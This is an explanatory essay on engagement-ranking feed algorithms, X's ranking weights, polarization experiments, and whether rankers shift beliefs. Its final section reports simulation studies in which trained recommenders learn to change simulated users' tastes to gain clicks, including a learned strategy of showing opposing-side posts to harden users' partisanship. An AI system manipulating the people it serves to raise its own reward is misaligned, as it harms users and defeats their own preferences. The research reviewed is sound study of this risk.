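# Engagement-Optimizing Recommender Systems as Narrow Influence Systems

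## What feed ranking is and why it bears on AI persuasion

A recommender system is software that picks items for each user from a larger stock and puts them in order. Netflix uses one to suggest films, and Amazon uses one to suggest products. On social media, the items are posts and videos, which appear in the feed, the scrolling list people see when they open Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). The part of the system that scores posts and sets their order is the ranker. Rankers matter to the debate over whether AI systems could change what large numbers of people believe or favour, known as the debate over AI persuasion. They already determine much of what billions of people read and watch, and researchers have run large experiments on how this affects political opinions.

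Most rankers predict engagement. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines engagement as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions, such as clicks, likes, comments, reshares and time spent watching. Companies have broader goals, such as advertising revenue and users who return next month, but those goals give a ranker little help in choosing a post for one person right now. Engagement is more useful because every post on the screen produces a signal within moments, even if the person only scrolls past. A weighted formula combines the predictions into a single score for each post.

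In an algorithmic feed, a ranker chooses and orders the posts. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. In the 2000s neither Facebook nor Twitter let people reshare a post, so a feed held only what the followed accounts had written themselves. Resharing then let posts spread from follower to follower, well beyond the author's own audience. Twitter worked almost entirely this way until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016, and people who ask for the chronological feed back roughly mean this older Twitter. TikTok has moved furthest from this model. Its For You page shows whatever the software predicts a user will engage with, largely regardless of whom they follow. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes Facebook and Instagram as moving in the same direction.

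Order matters even when the ranker leaves nothing out, because people rarely reach the end of their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so a post near the bottom was likely to go unseen. Newest-first order also affects which posts people see, and it favors accounts that post often. *What Recommendation Algorithms Do*, a chapter of the online textbook Social Media, Ethics, and Automation, counts it as a simple recommendation algorithm. An experiment that switches people between a ranked feed and a newest-first feed therefore compares two ways of choosing posts, and it cannot show what people would think without a feed.

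Something like three billion people a month see a ranked feed on Meta's apps, not counting TikTok, YouTube or X. The best lower bound comes from *Meta still has the widest social media reach* (Hutchinson, 2026), which reports that Facebook and Instagram each have more than 3 billion monthly users. Both apps rank the feed by default. Broader figures are less reliable measures of how many people see ranked feeds. Meltwater's *Digital 2027 Report* (2026) puts the number of social media users at 5.81 billion. The agency We Are Social, Meltwater's partner on that report, gave 5.79 billion in April 2026, about 70% of the world's population, but cautioned that it counts "user identities", which may not be separate people. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) gives 3.64 billion people a day for Meta, but that total includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which people use mainly for private messages.

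Despite that reach, a ranker is a narrow system, meaning an AI system built for one kind of task, without general abilities or open-ended goals. Given a user and a post, it estimates how likely the user is to engage with the post. It writes nothing, and its score has no term for the user's views on taxes or immigration. Narayanan writes in AI Snake Oil's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* that recommendation algorithms are probably the type of AI that most shapes people's experience online. A narrow system can have wide effects because people adapt to it. Creators notice which posts do well and make more of them, so a ranker can change what people post without being programmed to do so. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, some US politicians became less civil online because uncivil posts got more attention.

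### Attention, behaviour and belief

The claim that algorithms influence people can refer to attention, behaviour or belief. Influence on attention changes which posts a person sees and for how long. A ranker necessarily has this influence because it chooses which posts to show. Influence on behaviour changes what people do, both on the platform (clicking, commenting, resharing) and away from it (voting, donating, attending a protest). Influence on belief changes what people think is true and what they favour, including how they feel about other groups of people.

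People often confuse influence on what users see and do on a platform with influence on what they believe. In 2023, the academics who had worked with Meta on experiments around the 2020 US election published their first papers. The University of Texas at Austin's announcement, *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, described algorithms as "extremely influential" in what people see and in their experience on the platform. It also reported that three months of altered feeds had not notably changed participants' political attitudes or their behaviour off the platform. Both statements are true, and quoting only the first is misleading. A ranker's score rewards attention and on-platform behaviour, so we should expect it to influence those. Whether it also influences beliefs has to be measured separately.

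### How researchers measure the effect of a feed

If a survey finds that heavy Facebook users are more partisan than light ones, the feed may have made them so, or partisans may enjoy arguing on Facebook. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by randomly assigning some users to an altered feed while others keep the usual one (the control group). If the groups are large, they will be nearly alike in age, income, party and temperament, so any later difference too big to be chance must come from the feed.

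*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested alternative feed rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. Participants installed a browser extension on their computers. Each time they opened one of these platforms, the extension sent the top 30 to 50 items to the researchers' server, which could reorder, delete or add posts before the feed appeared. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the platform's own ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative raised posts that showed compassion and reasoning and lowered insults and moral outrage, while another mixed in news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants answered surveys when they signed up, in the week before the presidential election and in the week before the inauguration, so the researchers could compare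 how much each group had changed. The final sample was 9,386 people.

This research often examines two outcomes, issue polarization and affective polarization. Issue polarization is how far apart, and how consistently partisan, people's policy opinions are. It is higher in a country where everyone who wants higher taxes also wants stricter gun laws and votes for the same party than in a country where people hold those opinions in every combination. Affective polarization is the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and their warmth toward the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives her own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50. Affective polarization can be high even when issue polarization is low, since neighbours who agree on most policies may still rate each other's parties at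 10. In the United States, the thermometer gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the last four decades, according to the figure Stray and colleagues use.

Surveys use different scales, so researchers restate effects in standard deviations (SDs). The SD measures how much people differ on an outcome; where answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. In a hypothetical experiment with 2,000 people, half are given an altered feed. The thermometer gap averages 50 points in the control group, with an SD of 30, and 48.5 points in the altered-feed group. The gap is 1.5 points smaller with the altered feed, an effect of 0.05 SD (1.5 divided by 30). This small effect would move a person from the middle of the population, ranked by size of gap, to about the 48th percentile.

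Two groups of 1,000 will differ a little by chance, so the difference may not be an effect at all. The standard error, the typical size of such chance differences, is 30 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 1.34 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 1.1. Because this range includes zero, the researchers would report a null result, meaning that the experiment detected no effect. But the range also includes a fall of 4 points, which would undo more than six years of the American trend. The experiment does rule out larger effects, such as a fall of 10 points or a rise of 5.

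With 8,000 participants, the same experiment would have half the standard error. If the gap again fell by 1.5 points, the interval would run from a fall of 2.8 to a fall of 0.2. Because that interval excludes zero, the researchers would announce that the feed reduces polarization, even though the feed had not changed. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many participants, which is why even big, expensive studies struggle to tell a very small effect from none.

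Real feed experiments have found effects of about this size. Across their five alternative rankers together, Stray and colleagues found a fall of 0.027 SD in an index of affective polarization that combines the thermometer with questions about being friends with supporters of the other party. On the thermometer alone, the gap narrowed by 1.5 points, about two and a half years' worth of the long-run increase, as participants grew warmer toward the other side and cooler toward their own. The result deserves some caution because the researchers tested ten outcomes, which raises the chance of a false positive. However, the estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction, and the researchers had announced in advance that they would pool them. The figure is also probably too low, because the extension could not change feeds on phones, where most scrolling happens. By comparison, a meta-analysis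 the researchers cite found that exercises designed to reduce partisan hostility had an average effect of 5.4 points, though most were one-off sessions and it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

The experiment also shows that a feed's effect on one outcome is a poor guide to its effect on another. The altered feeds cut active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and raised it on X by 0.32 minutes. None of them, including the feed with extra news, had a detectable effect on how much people knew about the news.

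### Two opposed inferences

In the best-known experiments, conducted in 2020, researchers altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users and detected no change in issue or affective polarization. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side, said in the University of Texas at Austin announcement that they did not know why. Three months may have been too short, the platforms may have already influenced people long before the study, or people may have too many other sources of information for changes to one feed to matter. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for reasoning from feeds to more capable AI, and people have drawn opposite conclusions.

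Some people find these results reassuring. News coverage at the time leaned this way, and Axios' *New research suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization* concluded that America's growing polarization "can't fully be blamed on social media". Some go further and infer that we should worry less about mass persuasion by AI. They reason that feed-ranking software had billions of users, a long record of each one's clicks, a new chance to show them something every few seconds, and years of work by highly paid engineers. If changing how it works barely affected anyone's politics, the obstacle probably lies in people, whose opinions rest on family, party, work and decades of other news, and who forget most of what they scroll past. A more capable system would face the same obstacle, and perhaps get less of people's time. Even the rankers that Stray and colleagues tested, most of them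 designed specifically to reduce polarization, shifted it by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

The opposite inference starts from the fact that engineers never trained the feeds to persuade. An engagement ranker scores a click the same whether the person clicked in agreement or in anger, and its training doesn't reward changing anyone's mind. We should therefore expect weak effects on opinion, and they tell us little about a system trained to change opinions. Such a system could also do things a ranker cannot. A ranker can only choose among posts that people have already written for other readers. It cannot write an argument for one particular person, respond to the objection and try again. Even the rankers that researchers designed to reduce polarization in 2024 only moved, removed or inserted existing posts, and nobody had trained them on whether participants' views changed.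 On this view, the 2020 experiments limit how large the political side effects of optimizing for engagement can be, but the strength of deliberate persuasion by a capable system remains unmeasured.

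## How a ranker chooses posts and what it amplifies

How much feeds can teach us about AI persuasion depends partly on what their software does, and outsiders can now find out most of this for X. In August 2026 X published a major update to the code of its For You feed, including the numbers that set how much a predicted like or reply counts. Much of what follows about X comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk-through of that code. Facebook and TikTok keep their ranking code private, but leaks and press reports suggest that they use the same basic design.

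### From a few thousand posts to 35

When someone opens the app, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some of them from accounts the person follows. To find the rest, a model represents the person and the available posts as lists of numbers and uses these to select posts the person seems likely to engage with. The person's list combines a lasting profile with recent actions, so a week of watching football clips should bring more football into the pool before ranking starts.

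The ranker then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate post. These include how likely the viewer is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, report it, or follow or mute its author, and how many seconds she will spend looking at it. X describes the ranker as a transformer, the type of neural network that chatbots use, based on the company's Grok model. The ranker scores each post independently of the other candidates, so X can store the scores and reuse them if the viewer refreshes within three minutes.

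A value model turns the predictions into a single number. It multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + (weight₃ × prediction₃) + …

Liking and replying have positive weights, while muting and reporting have negative ones. The ranker learns its predictions from data, but people at the company set the weights, which reflect their judgement about what the feed is for.

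Fixed rules then adjust the scores. X multiplies the score of any post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75. If one author has several posts among the candidates, the best keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the one after that 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. X may move a new post from an account with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around 15th place. Another rule spreads out similar posts. X then keeps the top 50, removes any that break its visibility rules (which are stricter for accounts the user doesn't follow), and shows 35.

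Rules like these can fail when scores vary enormously. Facebook tried to demote some political posts by cutting their scores, in some cases by half. But a few posts scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed (Nieman Lab 2021, citing a Washington Post story on internal documents).

Finally, the viewer responds, even if only by scrolling past. Researchers who study X's feed explain in Fast Company Middle East that platforms compare their predictions with what the person did and use the result to tailor what they show next. This loop works one post at a time. Whether a ranker could also learn to change its users over months is a separate question.

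### How one weight changes the order

Suppose a ranker is choosing between two posts for the top of someone's feed, a friend's photo of a new puppy and a stranger's jibe at people who vote for the other party. The value model gives a like a weight of 1 and a reshare a weight of 2 (these numbers are invented), and the company is deciding whether to raise the weight on replies from 1 to 5.

| | Puppy photo | Political jibe |
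|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a reply | 2% | 8% |
| Chance of a reshare | 1% | 2% |
| Score if a reply weighs 1 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Score if a reply weighs 5 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

At the lower weight, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.24 and ranks above the jibe, which scores 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.17. At the higher weight, the photo's reply term rises from 0.02 to 0.10 and the jibe's from 0.08 to 0.40, so the jibe ranks first, with 0.49 to the photo's 0.32. The order flips once the reply weight passes about 2.2. The posts, the viewer and the predictions are the same throughout, so a decision to count replies more can put more insults in the feed without anyone intending it.

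In X's August code, the weights for a report (−234) and a like (0.5) multiply the chance that a particular viewer will report or like the post. The formula doesn't count the reports or likes a post already has, so users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. People often misread published weights this way. Rare actions also need large weights to affect the score noticeably. On X, a 5% chance of a like adds 0.025 to a post's score, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report subtracts 0.023.

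### Weights that platforms have used

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe the weights in the new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

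Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected time on the site to fall. The documents also show a business motive. Likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave. Staff had little over a month to decide how much weight a like should have relative to a comment, according to an internal note that the broadcaster KVIA reported on. They surveyed tens of thousands of users, searched the company's data, and relied on trial and error for the rest.

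Twitter published part of its ranking code in the spring of 2023, before it became X. The release was heavily redacted, as Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* points out, but it included weights. The table's April 2023 figures come from PostEverywhere, a company that sells posting software. For August 2026, the table combines the blogger's walk-through, Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026), and a later list of changes by an X user. A dash means that none of them gives a weight.

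| Predicted action | Twitter, April 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Following the author | – | 4 |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 |
| "Not interested" or similar feedback | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

In 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. By August 2026, it counted ten times as much as a like, and the largest positive weight among the main actions was for copying a link, which people probably do to send the post to someone elsewhere.

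These weights keep changing. Twitter had already changed its 2023 file once when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* appeared. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the list of changes compiled by the X user Mick, tracks the weight on "not interested" through the autumn of 2026 as it went from −43.2 to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, and the weight on a like rose over the same period from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty for "not interested" therefore shrank slightly relative to a like, from about 86 likes to 79.

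Less is publicly known about other platforms' rankers. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) cites a December 2021 report that TikTok's ranker predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. Facebook also uses viewing time in many of its ranking models, according to *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023). Neither company has published a table like X's.

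### How A/B tests tune the weights

Engineers have no theory for deciding whether a reply should weigh 5 or 13.5, so they run A/B tests. Like researchers' feed experiments, these compare two versions of the ranker on random groups of users, but companies mostly look at whether people comment more, visit more often and keep coming back. If they do, the company applies the new weight to everyone and starts the next test from there. The changes in X's "not interested" weight fit this pattern. The first two were increases of exactly 10%, which suggests that engineers tried a slightly higher value and then did so again, although this is an inference from the numbers.

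A/B testing is therefore a second layer of optimization. The ranker selects posts that are likely to get a response now, and companies use A/B tests to choose the ranking weights that keep people using the product. Facebook's 2018 change did well by that standard in tests that August. Time spent fell, as the company had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many said that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

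An ordinary A/B test also misses how people who post will react. If 1% of users get a ranker that favours comments, a publisher still gets 99% of its traffic under the old weights and has little reason to change what it posts until everyone has the new ranker. In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook that the new formula rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. His example was a BuzzFeed post on things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook traffic and had reason to complain, but Facebook's own researchers were hearing similar things from political parties. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. This is the party's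 account of its own motives, and it may have suited the party to blame Facebook.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this response mathematically. Each creator chooses how much effort to put into quality, which users like, and into tricks such as clickbait headlines, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user would still rather see than nothing. Creators therefore add tricks, along with enough quality to keep users willing to view the item. As a result, better items contain more tricks, a pattern the researchers also found in Twitter data. Users can end up worse off than if the platform picked at random among items they would accept, since random picks give creators no reason to add tricks. The platform can even get less engagement than it would by ranking on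 quality. The model is highly simplified (for instance, users judge an item perfectly before opening it), so it shows that these outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

### An audit of Twitter's ranker

A ranked feed may contain angry posts because the ranker favours anger or because the user follows angry accounts. Milli and colleagues audited Twitter to separate these explanations. Between February 11 and 27, 2023, they recruited 806 American users through an online work platform and had them install a browser extension. The extension covered the screen while it collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline. They also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

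Participants then rated all of these tweets, up to twenty, in random order. For each one, they reported which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

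The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 SD. Readers felt angrier after the ranked tweets, by 0.27 SD. After ranked political tweets, they felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08 SD. Readers reported more of every emotion the survey covered, including happiness. The researchers had expected ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, since platforms want users to return.

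These numbers measure how the tweets differed and how people felt right after reading each one, not lasting changes in anyone's politics. Milli and colleagues say the shifts in feeling may not persist. The numbers therefore can't be compared directly with the much smaller effects, a few hundredths of an SD, that Stray and colleagues found when they altered people's feeds.

The audit is strong evidence about what the ranker selects. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and tested 26 outcomes, and the significant ones survived a strict correction for false positives. Ratings of the tweets by GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results. However, the sample leaned young and Democratic, and people pay more attention when rating twenty tweets one by one than when scrolling. The audit also probably understates the ranker's influence. People follow accounts they discover in the ranked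 feed, so over the years the ranker has partly shaped the chronological timeline too.

### What people say they want

Participants wanted to see tweets like the ranked ones only slightly more than tweets like the chronological ones (by 0.06 SD), and for political tweets they wanted the ranked ones less (by 0.18 SD). Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. Economists would say that the ranker followed users' revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they want) and neglected their stated preferences (what they say they want).

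Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked on stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of about twenty tweets. The new timeline had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's. Its serious drawback was that almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

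Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility seemed to help. The timeline then had far less hostile content and no extra tweets from the reader's own side. These results come from a pool of about twenty tweets, roughly half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other side that people would accept.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, looked for the behaviour behind the gap. They gave 715 American users of X a standard questionnaire on 19 values, including tolerance, humility and hedonism, and collected each user's For You and Following feeds. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values. Among the posts that the ranker could amplify, those that clashed with the user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For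 You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). Most participants liked and reposted things they agreed with, but people replied to posts that offended them. Although replies were only 6.8% of interactions, they had an outsized influence on what the feed showed next, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The effect was stronger for Democrats, and Epstein declined to guess why.

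The data come from September and October 2024, and the study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, broadly agreed with the explanation. He told users that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke, and that a fifteenfold boost to predicted replies on friends' posts had cut it by an order of magnitude. The boost in the published code is smaller. For original posts between people who follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight of 5, which makes it four times as large. Bier gave no data, so the size of the improvement rests on his word. The fix works the same way as the puppy example, in that X changed the feed by changing how much a reply counted, depending on whose post it was.

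Other researchers have found a similar gap when they let people design the feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to express, and a language model scored posts for those values. The resulting order did not correlate with the platform's. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished posts that get engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. They also judged a feed by its overall balance of perspectives, which a system that scores one post at a time can't easily do.

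Stated preferences are not necessarily the truer ones, since someone filling in a survey may describe the feed she wishes she enjoyed. Ranking on values, like ranking on stated preferences, could leave people seeing only posts that agree with them, a prospect Epstein called "scary".

### When Facebook weighted comments and reshares less

Facebook has tested partly reversing its 2018 change on real users. Its data scientists had concluded that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They focused on a part of the score called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would share or comment on it. In early tests, weakening this part for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020.

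The company's integrity team, whose job was to improve the quality of content, wanted to go further. An internal Facebook plan proposed dropping the prediction of downstream shares for all posts, partly because the software that recognized civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. The experiment would track measures including misinformation, inflammatory content, the number of visits and MSI, the measure that had caused the problem. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader change in April 2020 but would not launch it if it meant "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

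Reducing harmful content did not always reduce user activity. Facebook eventually set the weight on the angry reaction, an emoji that users can choose in place of a like, to zero. Nieman Lab reports that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their level of activity did not change. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Facebook for more than four years, and Juliana Schroeder write that the company also removed the optimization for comments and reshares on political posts and reduced it on all other posts. It did so after tests in which removing some engagement incentives led to fewer bullying reports and fewer views of misinformation and violent content.

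Facebook announced part of this change in August 2021 as a shift in emphasis, but it actually removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares for civic topics, as Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* notes, quoting the Wall Street Journal. According to the same reporting, as Facebook demoted political content more generally, users complained more about misinformation, donations through its fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022, and users disliked the result. Engagement didn't rise either, according to Social Media Today, which concluded that many people enjoy political debate even when it feels divisive. These side effects came from a broad demotion of politics, so they are weak evidence about the narrower change in weights, but they do show that making a feed less engagement-driven doesn't necessarily make it better.

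People outside Facebook know its internal results through leaked memos and former employees, which usually give the direction of an effect without its size or margin of error. Still, the results agree with each other and with the audit of Twitter, which used a different method. It is reasonable to conclude that weighting comments and reshares heavily shows people more hostile and false material. The tests measured what users saw and did, but they provide almost no evidence on whether users' beliefs changed.

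Platforms also use signals other than engagement. CJR's *Facebook plans to show users even less political news* (2021) reports that in February 2021 Facebook cut political content for a small share of users in the United States, Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, surveyed them, and extended the test to four more countries after good results. Facebook said it had learned that some kinds of engagement are better signs of what people find valuable than others. X sometimes puts a survey in the 12th slot of the feed. Surveys are hard to scale because almost nobody fills one in about a given post, while every view yields engagement data. A platform can train a model on the few answers it gets to predict the answer for every other post, then give that prediction its own weight in the ranking.

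Quality labels are another option. In November 2026 X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. Mick found code that stops predicted replies from counting toward a post's place in the feed if it has the reply label, but could not confirm that the last switch needed to enable this was on. If it is, X has accepted that a reply can be a poor sign of interest and is trying to judge which replies to trust.

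### What a ranker lacks as a persuader

X's code supports the view that an engagement ranker isn't built to promote any particular belief. None of its sixty or so predictions is about a viewer's opinions, and a post that changed her mind would affect later rankings only through what she clicked on next.

The ranker can still affect people's feelings, as the Twitter audit found. Unlike a persuader with a goal, who would push everyone the same way, it pushes different people in different directions. Ranked tweets left both left-leaning and right-leaning readers feeling worse about the other side. Across a population, this could add to affective polarization while barely changing average opinion on any issue.

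The design also hinders sustained argument. Campaigners repeat a message and build a case in steps. X's ranker scores each post independently, so it cannot choose one post to prepare readers for the next. Rules applied after scoring work against repetition by lowering the scores of several posts by one author and spacing out similar posts.

A ranker can show only what people have posted. It can reward the people whose posts come closest to the argument that would persuade a particular viewer, and they may then post more. But that takes time, and their posts are still written for an audience rather than for one person. A feed of AI-written posts would not have this limit.

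## Whether a ranker can learn to change its users

A system scored on how well it predicts people's tastes could also raise its score by changing those tastes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this worry well known in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that if an algorithm's goal is clicks, the best solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he wrote, so the algorithm could gain by making people more extreme. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage, calls the claim bold and asks what evidence supports it. Computing's *Social media* reports that Russell repeated the claim in his BBC Reith Lectures, saying that the algorithm learns to modify the user's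 mind to maximize its own reward.

Researchers use the term "preference shaping" for when a system changes its users' tastes or opinions in ways that raise its own score, whether or not anyone intends it. A ranker can learn to do this only if several conditions hold. Its reward must depend on what users do later as well as on the next click. Its training must connect that later reward to an earlier choice of post, which usually means the system plans ahead. Users' tastes must respond to what they see, which is plausible because people in an experiment on X kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. Finally, the new tastes must produce more engagement than the old ones.

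### An example with two visits

Suppose a woman opens an app twice, and each time the ranker shows her one post. Post A is a football clip and post B is a rant about immigration. At first she has a 50% chance of clicking on A and a 30% chance of clicking on B. Seeing A doesn't change her tastes. Seeing B gets her interested in the subject, even if she doesn't click, and raises her chance of clicking on B next time to 80%, while her chance of clicking on A stays at 50%.

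| First visit | Second visit | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| A | B | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| B | A | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| B | B | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |

A ranker that maximizes only the next click shows A on both visits, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. A ranker that maximizes total clicks shows B first. It loses 0.2 of a click on the first visit but gains 0.3 on the second, because the user now wants something she didn't want before.

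The result also depends on the discount factor, a number usually below 1 by which systems that plan ahead multiply later rewards. If a click on the second visit counts for less than two thirds of a click now, showing A is again the better choice. With enough visits, showing B can be better even if it changes her taste only slightly. If seeing B raised her chance of clicking on B only to 55%, showing it would get fewer clicks than A over two visits, but over six visits it would get 0.3 + 5 × 0.55 = 3.05 clicks against 3.0 for A.

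The arithmetic would be the same if B were a chemistry lecture that gave her a lasting interest in science. Most people would call that education, so we can't judge from the numbers alone whether a change in someone's tastes is harmful.

### What researchers have simulated

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that train only on immediate results. In their simplest test with rewards, a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on its next move, much like showing post B first. A learner rewarded only for the current move should never cooperate, and learners with ordinary training almost never did.

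The researchers then added population-based training, an outer layer of selection that trains many copies of a learner side by side and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored higher and spread. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, although each one still trained only on its current reward.

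Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users came back more often when the top article suited them better. With the outer layer of selection, the recommender learned to predict clicks sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically one type of user came to dominate. A system can therefore also make its users more predictable by losing the ones who are hard to predict. The researchers built some drift into the simulation, so they found that selection could speed it up, and only for recommenders that were already more than 60% accurate.

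Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Because delayed rewards count, the recommender had an explicit incentive to plan ahead. It made 30 recommendations in a row to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point per click. The simulation assumed that seeing a post from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on posts from their own side, a rule loosely based on research into polarization.

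The system learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-leaning user, it recommended centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning. It then recommended mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on but which strengthened the user's taste for left-wing ones. For the second half, it recommended mostly left-wing posts, which the user clicked on. It did the reverse with right-leaning users and didn't polarize centrists, on whom the strategy wouldn't have worked. It used the same strategy with simulated users it had not encountered in training.

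The manipulative strategy gained few extra clicks, however. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first ten posts, and then stuck with whichever source had done best, got about as many. Kasirzadeh and Evans found it worrying that training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy when a cruder one would have done nearly as well. But a company would also have lost few clicks by choosing the cruder rule. The comparison is imperfect, because about three of the ten random posts would have come from the opposing side and polarized the user a little.

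Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared planning with short-sighted ranking. Their simulated users gradually came to like what they expected the feed to offer, and users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so a system could get more engagement from them. The planning system got 7.49 units of engagement, compared with 5.71 for the short-sighted ranker, and moved users' tastes much further from where they started. Judged by users' original tastes, the posts they chose were worth −0.08 under the planning system and 1.99 under the short-sighted one. The short-sighted ranker pushed tastes in the same direction, but less strongly.

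The researchers then trained a planning system that also earned credit for serving people's original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Judged by users' original tastes, the posts they chose now scored 6.21. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, below that of the ordinary short-sighted ranker, though the researchers describe the loss as slight. A company that cares mainly about engagement might well decide not to use such a system.

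In all of these studies, the researchers designed the simulated users to change in response to recommendations and made some users more profitable than others. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting where planning would lead to manipulation and that real settings may differ. The simulations are good evidence that ordinary training methods find opportunities to profit by changing users when those opportunities exist. They don't measure how common or how large these opportunities are among real people. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted preference influence occurs in practice.

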